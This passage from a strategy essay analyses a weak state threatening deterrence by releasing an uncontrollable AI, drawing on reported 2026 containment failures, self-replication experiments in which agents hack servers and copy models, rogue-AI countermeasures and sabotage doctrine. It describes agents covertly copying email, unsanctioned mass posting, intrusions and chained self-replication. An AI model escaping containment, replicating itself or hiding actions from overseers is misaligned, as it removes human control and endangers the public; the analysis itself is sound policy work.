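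The disclosures continued in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is evidence of worry rather than of another escape.

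The public record probably understates how often containment fails. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, all from the previous six months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found and publicised roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited in a decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. California has since sued the company, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's count may include very minor events. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology,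 an American non-profit, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

These cases can't be used to estimate W's monthly risk, but they help to divide it into how often the system breaches its isolation and what share of those breaches are irreversible. If W's system breached its isolation once every six months, roughly the rate of OpenAI's two best-documented cases in 2026, then a 0.5 per cent monthly risk of permanent escape would mean that about one breach in 33 was irreversible. None of the publicly known breaches has been irreversible. But W claims that nobody could recall its system once it was out, and if that is true, the irreversible share of its breaches should be far higher than one in 33.

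### What this implies for a poorer state

W has some advantages over OpenAI in containing AI, so OpenAI's failures don't mean that W would fail too. OpenAI trains many models, deliberately tests them on the tasks most likely to cause trouble, and gives them software tools because it wants to sell useful products. W needs one system that does nothing until the war. It can keep that system in a single building with no outside connection and accept that it will be useless for anything else. If W also keeps the system switched off for most of the year, it might have fewer breaches than OpenAI did.

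The advantage shrinks once W has to keep the system ready. If the building has no outside line, the system can't get out after an attack, so W needs a connection that it can open quickly. Until an attack happens, that connection is the weak point in the system's containment.

W would be worse than OpenAI at noticing and responding to trouble. OpenAI has a large security staff, and it called in an outside security firm and the METR investigators to find out what had happened. By November it had also agreed to give four independent evaluators "deep access" to its models. W would hesitate to show outsiders where it keeps its system. Even with its resources, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were in contact again after it thought it had solved the problem.

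OpenAI could also stop. Its September pause set it back against its competitors, as the company has complained, but did not put it at risk of invasion. If W finds a fault in its containment, the safe response is to shut the system down for 11 days or however long the repair takes. During that time W has no deterrent, and if S finds out, it has a reason to attack at once. W's officials would therefore be under pressure to keep the system running despite the known fault and to tell nobody.

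The off switch poses a similar problem. OpenAI has built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. W needs a switch like this to prevent accidents. But if W's switch still works after an attack, S will try to capture it, hack it or frighten whoever holds it. If it stops working when an attack begins, a false alarm will disable it just when W needs it most.

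### False alarms at the trigger

If W connects the release to an automatic trigger, the system can be released by mistake even if its containment works perfectly. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, raised a false alarm, and only Stanislav Petrov's judgement kept the error from going further up the chain of command. A fully automatic trigger would leave no one to catch such an error.

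Horowitz sees three dangers in using modern AI to detect an attack. Developers would have to train it on simulated data, because there have been so few nuclear attacks. Enemies or third parties might hack it or feed it false signals. And a government that trusted it might cut the number of watch officers, or its officers might stop questioning the system. The lack of real data may be a worse problem for W, because an invasion may begin with movements that look like an exercise, while a nuclear explosion is unmistakable at close range. W has also probably never recorded an invasion with its current sensors.

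Engineers can reduce the conflict between "always" and "never" by combining sensors. Suppose that in a crisis each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of falsely reporting an attack and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real one.

| Rule for release | Release in a crisis with no attack | Release after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an attack | 2% | 99% |
| Both of two sensors report an attack | 0.01% | 81% |
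| Any two of three sensors report an attack | 0.03% | 97% |

With the first rule, W would pass its break-even point after about five crises. The third rule is almost as safe as the second and works almost as often as the first, so good design can get W most of what it wants. This depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently. A large exercise by S near the border, a power cut across W's region or a hacker in the network that links the sensors could set off all three at once. The method also does nothing to prevent escapes. A capable AI system may try one route after another until it finds a way through several barriers, whereas faulty sensors do not search for a combination of errors that will let them fire.

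Horowitz is not convinced that governments would automate in this way. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, so both have reasons to keep people in charge. But W, which has no second strike, has more reason than most to automate. W could keep an officer as a last check, but S could then try to bribe or kill that officer.

Rules can also cause a disaster when they work as intended. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imaginary future in which rival states hand control of their drone fleets to AI. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by writing stricter red lines into the drones' instructions. The rules cover little at first, but they require excessive counterattacks, so the response to a small violation crosses a deeper line on the other side. Leaders who want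 to undo this find it difficult, and they look weak to their own citizens if they try. The automated conflicts spread into a global war that kills almost everyone.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility, not a prediction, and their story passes quickly over points where someone might have intervened. It still adds to the case of W a risk that better containment would not have prevented, because no machine in the story disobeys. W's leaders would also find a published trigger hard to relax, because S and their own generals would read any change as a retreat. If S replied with an automatic response to signs of a release, each side's trigger could set off the other's, much as Kahn's two published codes would have.

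### Theft, insiders and interference

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes from existing security research that AI companies cannot currently prevent a state from stealing their models. A company at the top of one widely used five-level security scale can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, but AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. W might do better, since it has fewer staff to watch and fewer connections to defend, but it would also have told the world that it had something worth stealing.

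A thief might be S, hoping to study the system and learn to contain it, which could reduce the danger. The thief could also be a third government that wants the same threat for itself, or a criminal group that believes W is exaggerating and runs the file to see what it can do. Unlike the theft of a warhead, the theft of a file would leave W with its own copy, so W might never know.

Insiders are harder to guard against because W's threat depends on having people who would open the containment after a defeat, which most people would refuse to do. Anyone willing to do that may also be willing to do it early, during a crisis that looks lost or after a quarrel with the government. An engineer who thinks the project is monstrous is also a risk, because they might copy the system to show it to a journalist or a foreign inspector and lose control of the copy. Each additional person with access makes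 it more likely that somebody survives to carry out the threat, but also that somebody lets the system out in peacetime.

A rival can cause an accident without meaning to. S will want to know whether the threat is real, so its hackers will try to break into W's data centre. They might disable an alarm to hide their presence, or open a connection to send information home, and the AI could use that gap to escape. A third state that wanted S and W ruined could send W's sensors false signs of an invasion. W can do little about either risk except add defences, and it will have trouble telling S's spying from the first stage of an attack.

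The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in shows how confusing an accidental escape can be. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive then accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. S would be much less forgiving if W's system got out by accident and turned up in S's hospitals or power grid, because it would look as if W had carried out its threat. W might not notice the escape, and if it did, its denial would arrive in the middle of a crisis.

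### Rewards for building something worse

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask whether deterrence under MAIM, with its mutual threats of sabotage, encourages states to build more dangerous AI. A state under such a regime needs AI systems that strongly favour it, monitor its rivals and push back against them. That gives designers a reason to encourage power-seeking, and more power-seeking systems are more likely to turn on people in general. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the net effect unclear, because states would train AI to favour themselves anyway and a regime that slowed development would leave more time for safety research.

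The argument applies more strongly to W. Under MAIM, a dangerous system is an unwanted by-product, but W's threat depends on the system being dangerous. W's threat also lacks the compensating benefit, because it does nothing to slow AI development and gives other weak states a reason to speed up. Each improvement that frightens S also lowers the accident risk that W can accept. In the running example, that limit falls to 0.7 per cent if a release would be ten times as bad for W. At an escape risk of 0.5 per cent a month, the cumulative risk would pass that limit in the second month.

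W's engineers might try to make an accident survivable by designing the system to stop working a few weeks after its release, if they knew how to do that reliably. But W would have to keep this time limit secret, because S might be willing to endure a few weeks of damage in exchange for W's territory.

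## How much harm a release would do

Most of the examples so far have assumed that H, the harm to S, is a hundred times G, its gain from attacking, so a 1 per cent chance of release was enough to deter. If H is smaller than G, S attacks even if it is certain that the system will get out. For example, S might accept a few weeks of damage in exchange for W's territory, and if so, it would accept any release it expected to contain.

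W's threat therefore depends on what an escaped AI system could do to a rich country that was trying hard to stop it. Nobody has seen this happen, and experts disagree widely about what would happen.

### What the experts expect

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their developers intend, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans. According to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo, he put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the next decade.

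Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) gives the time span as 6 to 12 months. Amodei's warning is often grouped with Hubinger's, but it describes much less harm. As the Los Angeles Times reported it, attacks on power grids, water systems, transport and banks could do billions of dollars of damage and might kill people without ending humanity. If S's economy produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as America's, then $30 billion of damage is a tenth of 1 per cent of a year's output, and S would probably spend more than that on the invasion. Damage on that scale would not deter a conquest, though the figure may be too low, since losing the whole internet would surely cost far more.

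Stuart Russell told AFP that fears of extinction do not concern current systems. He thought a later system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to convince people to start a nuclear war. He didn't expect humans to be able to predict the exact method, just as chimpanzees couldn't work out how humans might wipe them out. Russell gave no probability. He considered human misuse of AI, such as a terrorist attack, the higher risk for the next year or two. A deliberate release by W would itself be misuse, so that distinction should not reassure S much.

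Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who called the doomsday scenarios "sci-fi", argued that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment, but he gave no probability or date. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable. Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems. Franzen's first argument is weak, since an intelligent system need not care about people, and W would be threatening to release one that its own engineers don't trust. The second is much better, and S would rely on it.

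It is fair to question the motives behind such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public soon, and frightening claims make their products look powerful. That motive is a weaker explanation for Coxon, who made the same claim after leaving both companies. W has an even more obvious motive to exaggerate than the companies do.

S needs to know how likely a catastrophe is once W's system is out, and none of these people was estimating that. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers everything that might happen with AI in a decade, including the possibility that nobody builds a system capable of killing everyone. If W's system were as powerful as the ones Hubinger fears, the probability would presumably be well above 10 per cent, but it might be much weaker. W would also struggle to explain what it was threatening. Coxon, who was trying to alarm people, admitted that it was "very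 difficult to convey specific scenarios".

S's leaders and voters might judge the danger differently. Franzen reports that President Trump has shrugged off worries about AI outgrowing human control. He also cites a poll of about 2,300 people, from the same month, in which 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI. If the result is even roughly right, many voters would accept the danger as a leader's reason for backing down.

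S can decide how to act without settling the dispute. With the usual gain of 1 and possible loss of 100, even a leader who gives the pessimists only a one-in-ten chance of being right should hold back if the chance of a release seems higher than about 10 per cent. W's threat can therefore work even if S's leader thinks the pessimists are probably wrong, but not if the leader dismisses them completely.

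### Could the system spread?

A system that cannot copy itself stays in W's data centre, where S can bomb it or cut its power. To do lasting harm, a system probably has to get onto other computers and keep running there.

The longest-running evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute tests AI models on tasks that a self-copying system would need to do, such as passing the identity checks for a financial account or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

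The institute thinks these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tasks were simplified and the environment controlled. It also tests the steps separately. A model that fails some of them probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still be unable to complete them in sequence without being detected. A model that completed each of four independent steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

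Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an AI agent to break into a server, find login details, copy a language model and the software to run it onto the server, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 per cent between August 2025 and March 2026.

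Those models run on their companies' own servers and could not copy themselves, so they installed copies of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Qwen models did copy themselves. One of them, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip at $1 to $2 an hour, succeeded 33 per cent of the time. In a separate trial, the researchers gave this model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

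The targets were easy. Each had a single planted weakness and no defences, and each stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's name. A released system would have to find servers that it could break into and that had suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

All the agents copied a model because the researchers told them to, and the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. That matters a lot for the risk of an accident but much less for W's threat, because W can give the instruction itself. The refusals would not stop W either, since a government with its own copy of a model can retrain it until it complies.

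Whether an escape grows or dies out depends, as with a disease, on how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. Suppose each copy attempts one break-in an hour and survives for 10 days, which Air and colleagues cite as the typical time companies take to detect an intrusion. Suppose also that one attempt in a hundred reaches a vulnerable server with the right chips, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. If the agent succeeds at such a server 6 per cent of the time, each copy makes about 0.14 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. At 81 per cent, each copy makes about 1.9, and the number of copies grows until suitable servers run short. If defenders removed each copy within a day, even an agent with the 81 per cent success rate would make only about 0.19 new copies per copy, and the outbreak would die out.

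W also has to choose between a system that can spread and one that can do great harm. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, which limits where a copy can run. A smaller model can run in many more places but is less dangerous. Air and colleagues point out that small models are improving quickly, so W may not face this choice for long.

### Stopping a system that had spread

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three countermeasures the United States could take alone and at short notice if a system spread worldwide. He assumed the worst case, an AI that could survive without human maintainers and was threatening people on a large scale.

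The most drastic way to stop a released AI is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse creates damaging voltages in the electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows cuts it tenfold, so many data centres might survive. Power grids, which people need to fight back, probably would not survive. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this is a viable option.

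Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. The largest network operators could withdraw the routing information that lets other networks reach them, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Another option is to switch off the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables. This would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still work.

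Shutting down the internet would seriously harm banking, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run infrastructure, and it would not remove any copies of the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies afterwards, and organise that work without the internet.

The third countermeasure is to use AI against AI. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the system and delete them. A hunter could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to make do with whatever computers it could hack. But the restrictions that kept a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win, and a hunter without them might become a second rogue system. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two countermeasures,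 but they are still highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, which makes prevention more important. W could quote that conclusion to S, but it applies only to a system that has already spread worldwide and threatens humanity. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, and suggests that these would probably be better when the targets are known. OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 by ending the test runs.

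Unlike the United States in Vermeer's scenario, S would also have the advantage of choosing when to attack. Vermeer assumed there was no time for lengthy coordination, and thought governments would have more options if they had prepared together beforehand. S could spend months making arrangements with network operators and rehearsing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

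Preparation doesn't reduce H to zero, because H includes the harm done by the response itself. If S had to cut itself off from the internet for two weeks to defeat W's system, it would lose two weeks of trade and public services even though its defence worked.

### W's system against S's

The same AI system might devastate a country with poor defences but do only minor harm to one whose own AI is far more advanced. W is the weaker state, so S will probably have the better AI.

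The AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If W builds on an open model and S has the leading AI companies, S will have had better models for several months. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders recognise a capability and when malicious actors can use it. S can spend that time using its stronger models to find and fix weaknesses in its networks before W's system can exploit them.

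If S's defences became good enough, W's threat would no longer work. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, neither a rogue state's AI nor an openly published one would threaten humanity's survival. The essay describes such defences as difficult to achieve.

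Even partial progress in S's defences could eventually make W's threat too weak to deter an attack. Suppose that a release would do S 100 units of harm today, that S would gain 1 unit by attacking, and that S sees a 5 per cent chance that an attack would lead to a release. The expected harm is 5 units, so S holds back. If S's defences halve the harm every year and nothing else changes, the expected harm falls below 1 unit after about two years and four months. S may simply wait until then. To stay protected, W would have to keep building more dangerous systems, and its engineers would have to learn to contain each one.

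However, the harm could also grow if AI systems get better at attacking faster than defenders can adapt. S may defend its military networks well while its hospitals and water companies run equipment that nobody has updated in years. Even if S cleared its own computers, copies running in countries that cannot or will not remove them could break in again later. Better computer security would also do little against an AI system that could make a pathogen, though Russell treats that as a danger of future systems. The tests by Air and colleagues cannot show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because the targets had no defences.

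W might quickly close the gap by stealing a model as good as anything S has, since AI companies probably can't protect their models from a determined state. W would then want S to know how capable its system is. But if S learned that the model came from one of its own companies, it could study the original, look for weaknesses and train its defences against it.

W can get an openly published model cheaply and without spies, but so can everyone else. S therefore already faces the danger that some other government or criminal group will set the model loose, and leaving W alone does little to reduce that danger. W's threat deters S only to the extent that W can make the model more dangerous than others can, for instance by training it further to break into computers or by giving it far more computing power at the start.

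### When the harm is moderate

A release that S could contain within weeks might still deter a smaller attack. The table shows how likely S must think a release is before it should hold back, for a conquest worth 1 to S and for a limited attack, such as a border raid, worth 0.1. The table assumes that S would keep what it gained.

| Harm to S | Conquest (gain of 1) | Limited attack (gain of 0.1) |
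|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | Cannot deter | 20% |

The threat is also easier to believe if a release would do less harm. S has good reason to doubt that W would risk its own destruction over a border raid, but W might well accept a few weeks of disrupted networks, especially if its economy depends on them less than S's does. S might then put the chance of release at 20 or 30 per cent, which would deter the raid even in the bottom row.

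Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyberattacks have largely fallen short of what strategists expected, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the harm. He thinks the main constraint has been a shortage of human experts, which AI is likely to ease. If he is right, W could do more damage than earlier attackers, but S would have little experience from which to judge how much.

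At this level of harm, though, W has less need for a system nobody can control. The same advances would give W better hacking tools, which it could aim at S and switch off when S withdrew. Such tools would spare neutral countries and leave W something to offer in negotiations. An uncontrollable system has an advantage over these tools only if it would do much more damage or would keep running after S had destroyed W's government.

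## Whether rivals should strike or sabotage first

W's system may escape at any time while it exists, and S could end that danger by destroying it. This gives S a reason to attack even if it wants no territory or anything else from W.

### The case for acting early

Even if nobody ever threatens W, an escape risk of 0.5 per cent a month comes to about 26 per cent over five years. If S would lose 100 from a release, its expected loss from tolerating the system is about 26 over those five years, while conquering W would gain it only 1. W's neighbours and neutral countries face the same risk, so S might find allies for a preventive attack who would never have joined a conquest.

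S also has limited time to act safely. While W is still training the system, S can probably bomb the data centre without releasing anything. Once training is finished, bombing may release the system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar deadline for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have to attack the project before it succeeds, because afterwards they could not. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack, using cyber weapons or conventional missiles, in the hope that it would lead only to a limited war.

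Suppose a strike during development would stop W for good and leave S worse off by 5, counting any war that followed. The strike spares S a loss of 26 if W would otherwise have finished, so it is worthwhile if S thinks the chance of that is above 19 per cent. S could therefore have good reason to strike even if it thought W would probably fail or was probably building something harmless. But a government that struck at odds of 19 per cent would be wrong about four times in five, and each mistake would be an unprovoked attack on another country.

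### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for sabotaging a rival's AI is MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025. It deals with a different danger, that one great power might build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the expectation of sabotage will keep governments from trying.

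Rivals would target the AI project and the data centres and other infrastructure it needs. They would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and threaten wider hostilities as a last resort. They would act before the project neared completion. Hendrycks' main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next.

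Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* how this arrangement is supposed to stay stable. States would announce which activities they found most threatening and respond in steps, so that a rival could stop before the conflict escalated. They would also negotiate over the red lines, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that others thought they were preparing to rush to superintelligence. The aim is to keep every project visible and vulnerable for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

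Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a proportionate response to a rival seeking complete power. S could not use that defence against W, because W does not expect its system to obey it and so is not bidding for dominance. S could appeal to Hendrycks and Khoja's secondary concern, the loss of control. They write that even a state's allies would have good reason for grave concern if it began a recursion, because an escape would threaten them too. That reason applies at least as strongly to W's system.

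But MAIM works only if every project stays vulnerable to sabotage, whereas W's system protects W only if S cannot safely destroy it. W could even use its threat to defeat MAIM, by warning that any attack on its AI project would release the AI inside. It could then continue a bid for dominance while the threat deterred sabotage.

### Seeing the danger in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that MAIM describes how states would behave. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which include whether a retaliatory attack would succeed and whether the weapon would stay under control.

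They argue that because AI improves gradually, a state can get past red lines in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, until it has everything it wanted. Strategists call this salami slicing. Detection is also difficult because a government might hide its computing underground or spread it over many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the central objection to MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of what an AI system can do are often badly wrong.

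*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposed red line comes too late. If a recursion could produce superintelligence quickly, rivals would have almost no time to notice it, decide and act. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja think it's a mistake to judge MAIM by the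 standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM relies on stopping a project beforehand rather than punishing anyone afterwards.

That answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's list. For example, an attacker that only wants to wreck a project does not need a force that can survive a first strike. The reply on timing and detection is more convincing for the United States and China than for W. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to hide easily. But a finished model is a file, and W could run it on far less equipment than it took to train. If W further trained an openly published model, it might never need a large data centre.

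W's red line, by contrast, is very easy to see, because W has to announce its threat for it to deter anyone. But W would be foolish to announce it before the system was ready, so S would get its first clear warning at about the moment when attacking became dangerous. To strike earlier, S would have to act on suspicion, and the arithmetic above shows how often S might be wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran is in some ways a better model for W than either superpower. The United States attacked Iran, which had no finished nuclear weapon, but has not attacked North Korea, which has tested several. W's leaders could easily conclude that they should finish quickly and in secret, and S's leaders that they should look harder for W's project and strike sooner.

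### What sabotage could achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers who find that someone has tampered with a model can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

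Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts sabotage as effective if it delays the leading country by at least six months. If W finished its system six months late, the chance of an escape within the original five years would fall only from 26 per cent to about 24 per cent. With H at 100, the delay would reduce S's expected loss by about 2, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if S lost less than that by carrying it out.

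Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. He estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack American AI, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance overall. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about two nuclear powers, and the figures for S and W would differ. S would be much more willing to attack a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and W would be less willing to back down because it fears conquest if it gives up the system.

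Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised the related problem that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, since it would lose no more by being sabotaged than by giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage still slows the rival down, because it has to spend money on protecting its work, and that heavy protection reveals its intentions. But W needs bunkers, hidden copies and spare power supplies to make its own threat work, so spending money on them would not divert it from its plan.

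If W's data centre has no outside connection, hackers may be unable to reach it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence under MAIM would depend on ballistic attack alone, which they call "dangerously unstable". The problem is worse for W's system. W has to isolate it to keep it from escaping, which rules out gentler sabotage and leaves S with bombs, the method most likely to set it loose.

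S would have some choice in how to attack. Delaney's list of possible attacks on AI projects includes cutting fibre-optic cables and damaging grid connections, either of which might make W's system less likely to escape. S would be sensible to cut the data links first, then the power, and destroy the building last. Delaney also lists assassinating leading researchers, but that would be a poor way to deal with W, because those researchers might be the ones keeping the system contained.

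S could use salami slicing too, weakening W's system through a series of small acts without ever launching a recognisable attack. W's leaders would be unlikely to risk a catastrophe over a cut cable or a hacked supplier. W could respond by making its trigger more sensitive, but then an ordinary power cut might cause a release.

The best result for S would be to disable the system without W finding out. Suppose S planted a hidden flaw in W's model that would make copies stop working outside W's data centre. W would think it still had a deterrent, and S, knowing otherwise, could invade when it chose. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about states that enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised their systems, which can leave both sides expecting to win. W would be right to worry about this, and might run tests or drills to check, despite the risks. S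 would have to trust that the flaw worked, because it could not test it.

### Striking a finished system

If W has completed its system, S has to compare two chances of a release. One is s, the chance that a strike causes it, and the other is a, the accident risk over the years S would otherwise live with the system. Call the cost to S of the strike and any war that follows C. If a strike either destroys the system or releases it, striking is better when

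s × H + C < a × H.

If the war cost nothing, S would prefer to strike whenever s was less than a, which over five years means a chance of less than 26 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the cost of the war and the number of years S considers, assuming that H is 100 and the monthly escape risk is 0.5 per cent. S should strike only if the chance of causing a release is below the figure shown.

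| Years S expects W to keep the system | War costs nothing | War costs 5 | War costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.8% | Never strike |
| 5 | 26% | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% | 25% |

S would probably strike if it saw W's system as a permanent danger, and hold off if it expected W to dismantle the system within a year. W has some control over what S expects. It would be safer if it declared its threat temporary and S believed it than if it wrote the threat into its constitution.

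The formula leaves out the most likely failure, a strike that neither releases the system nor destroys every copy. Suppose S expects a 10 per cent chance of a release, a 50 per cent chance of destroying every copy, and a 40 per cent chance of leaving at least one copy in W's hands. If the surviving copy still has a 26 per cent chance of escaping, the total risk after a strike is 10 per cent plus 26 per cent of 40 per cent, or about 20 per cent. The strike would then reduce the risk by only 6 points, barely enough to justify a war that cost 5. If S had only a 30 per cent chance of destroying every copy, it would gain almost nothing. The outcome would probably be worse than these figures suggest, because W would guard the remaining copy in expectation of another attack and might decide to release it.

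Doubt about W's claims also weakens the case for a strike. If S is not sure that the system exists, the risks from striking and from waiting shrink in the same proportion, but S's losses from the war stay the same. With s at 10 per cent and a at 26 per cent, a strike saves S 16 if the system is real and nothing if it is not. S would have to be at least 31 per cent sure to justify a war in which it would lose 5. If W makes its threat credible enough to frighten S, it may therefore also give S enough reason to attack.

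S also does not have to decide at once. Waiting another month carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an escape. If a strike today has a 10 per cent chance of causing a release, and a month's preparation would cut that to below about 9.5 per cent, S should prepare first. S has much less reason to hurry after the system is finished than before, unless it thinks W is about to make more copies or move them somewhere harder to find.

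Real governments may not follow this reasoning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war to stop a rival's superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, attacks might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China fighting a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They add that a state might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. W has few if any nuclear weapons and has announced that its system is dangerous, so two of the restraints they describe are largely missing. Leaders who think the danger is science fiction might still not launch a preventive strike on W, but the threat wouldn't deter them from invading either.

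### How accident risk changes the threat

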